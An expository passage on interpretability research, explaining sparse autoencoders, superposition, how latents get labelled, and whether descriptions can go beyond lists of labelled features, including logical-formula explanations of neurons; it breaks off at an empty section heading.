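# Can a description of a neural network say more than its labelled features?

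## Features, dictionaries and the question

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. They do this by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Since 2023, much of this research has involved splitting a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of features and giving each a short label, such as "legal clauses" or "cold weather". A researcher can then describe what the model is doing with a given text by listing which labels apply and how strongly. Researchers disagree about whether a description can say more than such a list, partly because "saying more" can mean at least three different things.

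### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, it computes a list of d numbers called an activation. The model's design fixes d, which is typically in the thousands. Researchers can treat an activation as a vector, which is a point in d-dimensional space or an arrow from the origin to that point. This lets them describe the directions of activations and the angles between them.

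Labelling individual neurons mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits such a neuron, so researchers look for something else to label.

Researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own state, that the network represents, such as a text being about tennis. This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three alternatives. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that the mixture "cat plus car" does not. The second includes only properties that humans understand, but AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might discover a chemical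 structure that no human yet has a concept for. The paper tentatively adopts the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

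f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where f(x) is the activation for the input x, aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and zᵢ(x) is the strength with which feature i is present. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". From its activation one should be able to learn that the text concerns tennis, that it mentions each of the two players, that the match was a final, that it took place in England and that the victory was decisive. The total number of features M is enormous, but only a few have a strength above zero for any one headline. This property, sparsity, carries most of the weight in what follows.

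The best-known evidence for the hypothesis is arithmetic on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also expect linearity because most of a network's computation consists of linear operations. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a feature in a single step if and only if the feature is a direction.

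*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers do not all mean the same thing by it. In the strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction. Several studies provide evidence against this, including one that found days of the week arranged in a circle. In the weak version, some features are directions, so finding a feature that is not a direction cannot refute it. The survey concludes that a claim of linearity has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

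An experiment with the board game Othello shows why the feature belongs on that list. Researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games, then fitted linear probes, each of which predicts some property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the researchers instead described each stone as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, probes on the same activations reached 99 percent.

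### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to need far more than d features. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network. They trained the network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

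The pentagon arrangement also produces false signals, called interference. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature present at strength 1 makes each of its neighbours look present at 0.31 and the two features across the pentagon look present at −0.81. The network can remove negative values with a ReLU, which replaces them with zero, but the 0.31 remains unless the network subtracts a threshold first. Interference does little harm when few features are present at once, because the errors then seldom add up. More dimensions also help, because the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with d.

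Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions are needed to store m features linearly when at most k are present at once. If a linear probe must recover the strength of each feature to within a fixed error, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. Because this requirement grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. If the recovery method can be nonlinear, only about k log(m/k) dimensions are needed, so requiring linear recovery takes more dimensions than linear storage alone.

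This analysis gives each feature two vectors. The network adds the representation vector aᵢ to the activation when feature i is present, and the probe vector bᵢ measures the feature. Applying the probe for feature i returns the sum over all features j of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, where zⱼ is the value of feature j and ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is an inner product, which is zero for vectors at right angles. The probe for "cat" therefore has to be nearly at right angles to the representation of "happy", but the representations of "cat" and "happy" can point in partly similar directions.

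### Sparse autoencoders

If activations have this structure, a researcher still sees only the activations and has to infer both the directions and the strengths. A dictionary is a learned set of directions whose sparse weighted sums approximate the activations. Sparse coding, the classical way to learn one, solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead computes the strengths in one pass through a small network. This is fast, but *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the strengths may be worse. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in the weaker method, because a stronger one might extract features that the language model itself cannot use.

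In the notation of Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, lightly adapted, an SAE computes

z = τ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here x is the activation. The SAE first subtracts a constant vector, b_d, from x. The encoder matrix W_e has m rows, one for each dictionary entry, and each row acts as a probe. The vector b_e shifts the results up or down. The function τ then sets most of them to zero. A ReLU removes everything negative, a JumpReLU removes everything below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest. The result is z, a list of m strengths. The decoder matrix W_d has m columns, each a direction of length 1. The SAE weights these columns by the strengths in z, sums them and adds b_d back to obtain x̂, its reconstruction of x. The dictionary is overcomplete, which means m is larger than d.

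Training adjusts the matrices and the constants to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term is the sum of the strengths in z, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Without some pressure towards sparsity, an overcomplete dictionary could rebuild x in infinitely many ways, and a researcher would have no reason to care about any one of them. A larger λ makes the descriptions shorter but the copies less accurate. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because it directly limits the number of active entries. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU with the sparsity penalty. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

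Neither term in the loss rewards a dictionary entry for having a meaning or for affecting what the language model does next. Bolik and colleagues therefore distinguish "feature" from "latent", two terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. A feature is something the language model represents, while a latent is one entry in a learned dictionary and may or may not match a feature. Bricken and colleagues, who use "feature" for both, left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

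An example with invented numbers shows how the parts work together. Suppose activations have three entries and the tennis headline produces x = (4.0, 1.5, 0.9). The dictionary contains a latent labelled "tennis" with direction (1, 0, 0) and one labelled "decisive victory" with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The constant b_d is (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) and b_e is zero.

Subtracting b_d from x leaves (3.9, 1.2, 0.4). The encoder row for "tennis" is (1, −0.75, 0), which gives 3.9 − 0.9 = 3.0. The row for "decisive victory" is (0, 1.25, 0), which gives 1.5. A further latent, "cookery", comes out at −1.55, and the ReLU sets it to zero, as it does every other latent in the dictionary. The decoder then produces x̂ = (4.0, 1.5, 0.5), so that

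x = b_d + 3.0 × "tennis" + 1.5 × "decisive victory" + (0, 0, 0.4)

The last vector is the error. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.16 for the error plus 0.45 for the strengths, or 0.61.

The encoder row for "tennis" tilts away from the direction for "tennis" just far enough to be at right angles to "decisive victory", so that a one-sided result in another sport does not register as tennis. A similar difference appears in practice. When Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, he found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The error may be noise, or it may contain part of the headline for which the dictionary has no entry.

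### Where labels come from

The equations supply directions and strengths but no words. To label a latent, a researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model and collects the excerpts where the latent is most active. A person or a language model then reads the excerpts and writes down what they have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the practice, gives an example in which the excerpts include lines about childhood memories, a deep appreciation of science and a rewarding career, and the resulting label is "Personal experiences or opinions". Earlier researchers checked activations against a fixed list of concepts. Language models can write labels without such a list and with little human effort, and in 2023 a group used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf warn that the wording depends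 on the prompt and on the model that writes it, and that language models tend to write broad, generic summaries. A label obtained this way describes when a latent is active. How the latent affects the model's output is a separate claim, and researchers have different tests for each.

### Three ways to exceed a vocabulary

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary in which every latent has a label. A description can say more than those labels by combining them, by adding new content, or by introducing new words or mathematics.

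A description exceeds its labels by combination when it expresses something no single label expresses, using only the labels and rules for joining them. For example, someone whose vocabulary includes "tree", "sidewalk" and "no" can describe a tree with no sidewalk, although no single word in it means that. Peng and colleagues imagine a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and, being short of words, coins "sidewalktree". The word is new, but it only abbreviates a combination, so it also counts as exceeding by combination.

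A description exceeds the labels by new content when it expresses in ordinary language something that no permitted combination of the labels expresses. Suppose the labels are "Ann", "Ben" and "debt", and they can be joined only with "and", "or" and "not". No combination of them can express that Ann owes Ben money rather than that Ben owes Ann, although every English speaker understands the sentence. The headline has the same problem, since the labels "Djokovic", "Nadal" and "decisive victory" fit it equally well whichever man won.

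A description exceeds its labelled features through new words or mathematics when it expresses something that existing human vocabulary has no word for. Before the chemist Kikunae Ikeda named umami in 1908, no combination of "sweet", "sour", "salty" and "bitter" would have conveyed the taste. For a network, the new expression might be an equation or a description of a shape. Describing the chemical structure that Elhage and colleagues imagined inside AlphaFold would require an expression of this kind.

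Whether a description says something new or only combines labels depends on the rules for combining them. If the rules include the form "… owes …", the sentence about Ann counts as a combination of labels. The answer also depends on the dictionary, because a larger one might contain a latent for Djokovic beating Nadal. A claim that a description says more than the labels therefore means little unless its author specifies the labels and the rules.

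The three claims should be kept separate because a researcher can accept the first and deny the third. Someone who thinks that every feature has a good English name can join names with "and" and "not" without seeing any need to invent new ones. A researcher can also hold the reverse view, that networks represent things no human has named, but that each of them has its own latent and lacks only a good label. Evidence for one claim may also be irrelevant to another. If "yellow and shovel" predicts a latent's activity better than "yellow" or "shovel" alone, that supports combining names but has no bearing on whether networks represent concepts without names.

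### Five positions and four questions of fact

Five positions have grown up around these possibilities.

- A large enough dictionary suffices: with enough well-labelled latents, a list of labels and strengths covers what the network represents.
- Labels need logic, because the condition under which a neuron or a latent is active is often a compound one that takes "and", "or" and "not" to state.
- A description has to state relations, whether between things in the input (who beat whom) or between parts of the network, where researchers trace circuits, the groups of interacting components that carry out a task.
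- Free text should replace the list, as in the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where one language model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text.
- Some of what networks represent calls for new words or for geometry, as with the curve of temperatures in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, a latent for extreme heat at the other, and neither label describes the curve.

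Four questions of fact divide the people who hold these positions, and experiments can bear on all of them.

Latents are additive when their joint effect or meaning equals the sum of their separate ones. The less additive they are, the less a reader can infer about the whole from a list of its parts. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics texts. If the network represented "the" and "physics" separately, together they would push the next-word prediction towards words that follow "the" plus words common in physics. A dedicated feature would allow a sharper prediction than that sum.

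The error in the toy calculation, which is what the dictionary left out, was small and could have been noise. In a real network, the error might contain features that a larger dictionary would recover, or structure that no dictionary of directions captures well. Dictionaries of different sizes may also divide the same activations differently. If so, the labels depend partly on the size the researcher happened to choose.

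Every position that starts from labels depends on whether those labels correctly describe what their features do. So does any comparison with these positions, because a rival description can beat a list of bad labels without showing anything about what good labels could express.

A language model can write a fluent paragraph about an activation whether or not the paragraph accurately reports what the network represents. A claim in the paragraph that is false about the input or the network is a confabulation. The case for describing networks in free text depends on how often confabulations occur and whether readers can detect them.

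## The case that a large enough dictionary suffices

The simplest position starts from the claim that an activation is a sparse weighted sum of features. If that is right, anyone who knows which features are present, and how strongly, can rebuild the activation. Labels make those numbers readable, so the tennis headline becomes "tennis, 3.0; decisive victory, 1.5". Whatever the list misses ends up in the error, and the only remedy on this view is to add more latents. If no label covers the fact that the match was in England, the dictionary was too small. People who hold this position claim that a complete dictionary would leave nothing for another kind of description to add, though they don't claim that today's dictionaries are complete.

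### From 4,096 latents to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that dictionary learning would return some idealized set of features if the dictionary had no size limit. A smaller dictionary represents roughly the same features with less specific latents. A researcher would then not need to know the right size in advance, because a small dictionary would give a summary and a larger one would add detail.

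To measure coverage, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked how much worse the language model became at predicting the next token. They compared this with the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. With 4,096 latents, the replacement did 21 percent as much damage as zeroing the layer, so the dictionary recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 percent. They expected a long tail of features, in which each further gain takes more latents than the one before, so the remaining 5.5 percent may be hard to recover.

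Their language model had a single layer of this kind. About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each dictionary accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One latent was active on both written mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

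The best argument for a larger dictionary comes from how the results changed with size. Training loss fell along an approximate power law as the researchers used more computation, so they could estimate the loss of a larger run in advance. They also found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it. If that relationship continues to hold, rare concepts lack labels only because the dictionary is too small.

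However, many of the added latents were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as being active on none of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2 percent in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. This seems to be mostly an engineering problem. *Scaling Monosemanticity* predates a training recipe that, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), kept the dead share to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Without such measures, the share can reach 90 percent in large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues described their set of features as incomplete and said they had no rigorous way to judge whether it captures the model's computations.

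### Why one dictionary might be the right one

Researchers state this position with varying confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the claim that sparse sums can approximate activations the "dictionary-learning hypothesis", and treats the learned directions as candidate features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and infers that the features in the sparse list must also be present in the activation, because training forces an accurate reconstruction. This doesn't follow, because an accurate reconstruction shows only that the dictionary's directions can add up to the activation, and many other sets of directions could do the same. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats recovering a particular structure as a separate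 goal from reconstruction and sparsity, which are what the training objective rewards.

Peng and colleagues offer an argument that could close this gap. Suppose a dictionary of M features describes every activation exactly, using at most K features per input, and the inputs cover every combination of K features. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features per input, and that a dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K features for some inputs to do so. Similarly, a person who has the word "sidewalktree" instead of "tree" needs a second word to remove the sidewalk when describing a tree.

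This theorem concerns exact and complete dictionaries, which nobody has. A further result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and trained on limited data. If the number of active latents is set appropriately, such a dictionary should recover the most common features in its training data, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones.

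Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 percent of the latents had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 percent. They conclude that larger dictionaries should yield more and more stable features, both broad and specific.

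These results are good evidence that many latents are more than accidents of one training run, but weaker evidence that a dictionary can be complete. A latent can recur in dictionaries of every size while something else always remains in the reconstruction error. The theorem also assumes that activations are exact sparse sums, which critics of the position dispute.

### Understanding each latent alone

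Even a complete dictionary would help a reader only if the labels could be read one at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, call this requirement independent additivity. Write z for the list of strengths and zᵢ for the same list with every entry except the i-th set to zero. An explanation e is independently additive if

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + … + e(z_m)

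The explanation of the whole list is the sum of the explanations of its entries. The meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. It is ordinary addition for vectors, but for labels it usually means putting words side by side. For example, adding "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" gives "big blue bouncy ball".

They argue that additivity is necessary because nobody could learn the dictionary without it. If a latent's meaning depended on which others were active, someone learning a dictionary of 25,000 latents would have to consider about 312 million pairs, and far more sets of three or four. Additivity also lets a researcher raise or lower one latent and understand the result without checking the rest.

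Ayonrinde and colleagues note that any dictionary with a linear decoder satisfies the condition immediately. That is true when the explanation is a vector, because the decoder only adds, but it isn't automatically true of labels. For example, "counterfeit" and "banknote" together describe something that is not a banknote. A reader who relies on a list of labels must therefore also assume that the meanings or effects of latents add the way their vectors do, and only experiments on real networks can test that assumption.

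### The shortest accurate description

Additivity permits many dictionaries, including useless ones, so a researcher needs some way to choose among them. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the one that gives the shortest description at a fixed level of accuracy. They imagine sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then a list of latents and strengths for each activation. Over a large enough number of activations the one-off cost of the decoder stops mattering. The length of each list, in bits, is at most about

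L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Here L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits needed to state one strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. Picking one entry out of D takes log₂ D bits.

Under the formula, doubling the dictionary adds only one bit for each active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of a dictionary of 25,000 latents for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With 65 latents active at a time and 7 bits for each strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. A dictionary of 50,000 would give a shorter description at the same accuracy if it cut the average number of active latents from 65 to 62. The formula therefore favours large dictionaries, but only while the extra entries reduce the number that have to be active.

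Both extremes take more bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one entry is ever active, but identifying it takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, but their formula adds the 7 bits for the strength, which makes about 2,006. With that correction, the dictionary of 25,000 still gives the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. Its copies are also imperfect, accounting for 93 percent of the variance, while the two alternatives lose nothing.

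They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, holding the reconstruction error constant. Wide dictionaries with few active latents learned what looked like whole digits from the training set. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest descriptions was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. A person would also describe a digit by its strokes, which is encouraging, but small images are very different from a language model's activations.

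By the same accounting, a combination should get its own entry only if it is common enough that the entry shortens the average description. Suppose "tree" and "sidewalk" are each present in 10 percent of scenes. If they occur independently, they appear together in 1 percent of scenes. Describing a scene then takes an average of 0.94 bits with two separate latents and 0.95 with three ("tree alone", "sidewalk alone" and "sidewalktree"). If they appear together in 9 percent of scenes, the two latents still need 0.94 bits, but the three need only 0.60. Minimizing the number of active latents instead would favor the three in both cases, because "sidewalktree" always replaces two active latents with one.

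Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried a similar approach, looking for the dictionary that minimised the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but they found that this total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Some dictionaries with hundreds of active latents scored well because their reconstructions were so accurate. Fixing the accuracy first, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, prevents a dictionary from offsetting many active latents with a more accurate reconstruction. It is still not known whether the shortest description of a large language model's activations is also the most readable one.

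### Two lists for one activation

Accuracy and sparsity do not always determine which list of latents describes an activation, even within one dictionary. If we add a latent with direction (0, 1, 0) and the label "newspaper headlines" to the toy dictionary, two lists give the same sum. The original description, 3.0 × "tennis" plus 1.5 × "decisive victory", adds up to (3.9, 1.2, 0) before the constant, and so does 3.9 × "tennis" plus 1.2 × "newspaper headlines". Both lists have two active latents and leave the same error, but only the original includes "decisive victory".

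This is the choosing problem for standard SAEs. The encoder returns a single list, but a different encoder trained for the same decoder might return the other one, and there is no reason to treat either encoder's list as the correct account of what the activation means. The sparsity penalty, which TopK dictionaries don't use, would favour the list whose strengths sum to 4.5 over the one whose strengths sum to 5.1. But researchers use that sum largely because the number of active latents is hard to minimise by gradient descent, and it is unclear why a smaller sum should make a description truer.

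Description length is a better tie-breaker. In an efficient code, a value that occurs with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so common strengths take fewer bits than unusual ones. Suppose that "tennis", when active, has a strength near 3.0 one time in eight and near 3.9 one time in sixty-four. Stating the strength then takes 3 bits in the first list and 6 in the second. If everything else takes the same number of bits, the first list, which includes "decisive victory", is shorter and therefore preferred. This reply uses no criteria beyond accuracy and length. It assumes that the shorter list is the better account of what the network represents, but the network could still be in an unusual state.

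Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by defining it away. Their definition of a dictionary B with at most k active entries requires that

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2k entries that aren't zero. The difference between two lists of k entries has at most 2k such entries, so two different lists can never produce the same vector. The toy dictionary breaks this condition, because 0.9 × "tennis" − 1.5 × "decisive victory" + 1.2 × "newspaper headlines" is zero. Randomly chosen directions satisfy it with high probability if there are enough dimensions. Trained dictionaries are not random, and Bricken and colleagues found clusters of related latents whose directions lie at small angles to one another. When directions are that close, two lists can differ in their labels and still give reconstructions that differ by less than the error.

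### How many lists there are

One might suspect that lists of labels are simply too few to describe everything a network can represent. They aren't. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with 50 active at a time allows

16,384! / (50! × 16,334!) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴⁶

different lists, before anyone counts the strengths. Each of the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues trained on could have its own list, with almost all the lists left over. (The number also shows how demanding the uniqueness theorem is. With a dictionary of this size, its condition on the inputs would require texts that exercise all 10¹⁴⁶ combinations.)

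Even when there are enough lists to go around, different situations can still get the same list. The list "Ann, Ben, debt" would not show who owes whom even if the dictionary had a trillion other entries of the same kind. Writing down 50 latents in a definite order from a dictionary of 16,384 (2¹⁴) takes 50 × 14 = 700 bits, while choosing the same 50 without an order takes about 486. Order can therefore carry about 214 bits, and English uses some of that capacity to mark who did what to whom. A list of active latents has no order, so that capacity is lost.

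A defender of large dictionaries can answer that individual latents can encode the structure. With one latent for "Djokovic wins" and another for "Nadal loses", the list for the headline is no longer ambiguous. But if a text reports two matches, the latents for two winners and two losers don't show who beat whom. That would take a latent for each ordered pair of winner and loser, or 999,000 latents for 1,000 players, to cover this one relation. They would fit in a dictionary of 34 million. But we can't tell by counting lists whether networks represent relations this way, with a separate direction for each case.

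### Whether word meanings split into parts

If latents are the vocabulary of a network, they might also be the parts from which it builds the meanings of words. "King", for example, might be some amount of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) compares this idea with holism about meaning, the view that words mean what they do because of their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit holism because they place words with similar meanings close together, and what matters is which words are neighbours rather than where in the space they lie.

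Grindrod argues by analogy that SAEs' ability to rebuild activations by adding latents does not show that the activations are made of those latents. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and we could reproduce many words by recombining them. The columns would still not be parts of the words' meanings. The argument that latents are parts of activations therefore has to rest on what the latents respond to.

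Grindrod's main example comes from the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 latents, four contribute noticeably to the activation for "growing". The strongest, at 45 percent of its maximum, responds to forms of "grow". The others respond to words that predict "me" or "myself" (15 percent), words ending in "-ing" (12 percent) and verbs about the body (8 percent). The automatic label for the last latent mentions physical force or effort, which fits the sentence badly, but the examples that activate it most strongly, such as "his knees flexed", suggest that it responds to verbs applied to parts of the body.

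The four latents describe the word's role in the sentence fairly well, but the one for "grow" supplies nearly all of the word's meaning, so they don't break that meaning down. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar difficulty for definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else must already pick out red things, so "coloured" adds nothing. Latents also vary in strength, and it is hard to say what a king with half the usual amount of "royal" would be.

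Grindrod thinks larger dictionaries make matters worse. A random sample of 25 latents from the language model Gemma 2 included references to salt, roofing materials, aviation regulations and video compression standards. None of these looks like a basic ingredient of other meanings. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents has more entries than the language has words, and nothing in training pushes it towards a small set of fundamental ones. Grindrod concludes that it is not currently plausible that word meanings are built from latents, and that latents are better seen as further items alongside words, with their own neighbours in the same network of similarities.

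Holism is still tenable on this account if features can be counted. There is always another direction between any two, so a network of meanings cannot have a node for every direction. But Grindrod thinks most of the directions in between mean nothing, since nobody expects there to be a concept halfway between salt and air conditioning.

The evidence is thin. It consists mostly of small samples of labels and one word, which Grindrod chose because so few latents were active on it. It also fits poorly with Peng and colleagues' finding that many latents from small dictionaries persist in large ones, although a latent for salt could persist at every size without being part of any other meaning. The evidence does limited damage to the case for large dictionaries, because a list can describe an activation accurately even if its entries are as complex as the words they help to explain. But defenders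 of large dictionaries do lose the hope of finding a finite set of simple meanings underlying the vocabulary, from which a reader could work out the rest.

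## The case for logical combinations of labels

Grindrod found a latent that responds to verbs applied to parts of the body, but its automatic label mentioned only physical force or effort. A formula such as "verb AND body part" would have fitted better. People who think labels need logic expect compound conditions like this one to be common, and the way neurons work gives them a reason to. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and responds if the total reaches a threshold. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), a paper on the early neuron models of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, shows that with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a threshold of two gives AND and a threshold of one gives OR. An input that blocks the neuron gives NOT.

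Most of the evidence comes from neurons in image networks rather than latents. People have marked the pixels that show a tree, a table or something red in large collections of images, so a program can check a proposed formula against every pixel.

### One concept for each neuron

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a way to match neurons to single concepts. It applies to convolutional networks, which use each neuron at every position in an image and so produce a map of where the neuron is active. The method runs the network on Broden, a collection of annotated images. For each neuron it finds the activation level that only 0.5 percent of positions exceed, and it counts the neuron as firing at those positions. It then compares the firing positions with the pixels of each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

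IoU = (number of places where the neuron fires and the concept is present) / (number of places where at least one of the two is true)

Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The concept with the highest score over the whole collection becomes the neuron's label.

Scores are usually low, partly because a neuron may fire on far fewer pixels than the concept covers. If a concept covers 5 percent of all pixels and the neuron fires on 0.5 percent, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every firing pixel shows the concept. *Network Dissection* and a follow-up from the same year, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledge that a neuron will also score badly if it detects something nobody annotated.

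### Searching for a formula

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the threshold and the score but replaced the single concept with a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula's length is the number of concepts in it. The comparison is pixel by pixel, so AND means that two annotations cover the same pixel. Two objects rarely cover the same pixel, so AND mostly joins an object to a colour or to the type of scene.

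There are too many formulas to try them all. Joining up to three of Broden's 1,198 concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT gives about 15 billion formulas. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. They scored every single concept, kept the best 10, joined each of these to every other concept in every permitted way, kept the best 10 again, and repeated this until the formulas reached a maximum length.

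A small example shows what beam search can miss. Suppose there are six places and three concepts, and the neuron fires at places 1, 2 and 3.

| Place | Neuron fires | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes |

Concept A shares two places with the neuron, and five places have at least one of them, so A scores 2/5, as does C. B scores 2/4, which makes it the best single concept. A search with a beam of one keeps only B. The best extension is "A AND B", which covers places 1 and 2 and scores 2/3. Adding C in any way lowers the score, so the search stops.

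However, "(C AND NOT A) OR B" covers places 1 to 4 and scores 3/4. The search never reaches it because "C AND NOT A" covers only place 3 and scores 1/3, which is too low to stay in the beam. A better formula, "(A AND B) OR (C AND NOT A)", covers exactly places 1, 2 and 3 and scores 1. The usual search cannot build this formula because it allows each concept only once and adds one concept at a time, never joining two compound parts.

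La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often beam search misses the best formula those rules allow. Their search calculates limits on the score that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula if another formula is certain to score higher. In the example, "A AND NOT B" covers places 5 and 6, where the neuron is inactive. Adding a concept with OR could gain at most two correct places and would keep both errors, for a score of at most 2/5. The other operators would leave no correct places. Since "A AND B" already scores 2/3, the search can drop "A AND NOT B" and everything built on it. It keeps "C AND NOT A" because its extensions might still reach 1.

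On Broden, where annotations often overlap, they compared this search with a beam of five for formulas of up to three concepts. Beam search missed the best formula for 9 percent of neurons in the network ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet. The optimal search took about 96 minutes per neuron in ResNet-18, roughly the same as an ordinary beam search. Checking all 15 billion formulas at 5 milliseconds each would take about two and a half years. (La Rosa and Gilpin give 400 million hours, but that figure seems to apply the 5 milliseconds to single pixel comparisons instead of whole formulas.)

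For the ResNet-18 neurons on which beam search and the optimal search disagreed, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. The higher-scoring formula is sometimes also easier to understand, as when "(table OR chair) AND dining room" replaced "(table AND dining room) OR lamp". But for another neuron, beam search found "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat" (IoU 0.0687), while the optimal formula was "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" (0.0691). Most readers would learn more from the version with "meat". Guaranteeing the highest IoU is useful only to the extent that IoU measures how good a description is, and differences this small are weak evidence that one description is better than another.

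### What the formulas found

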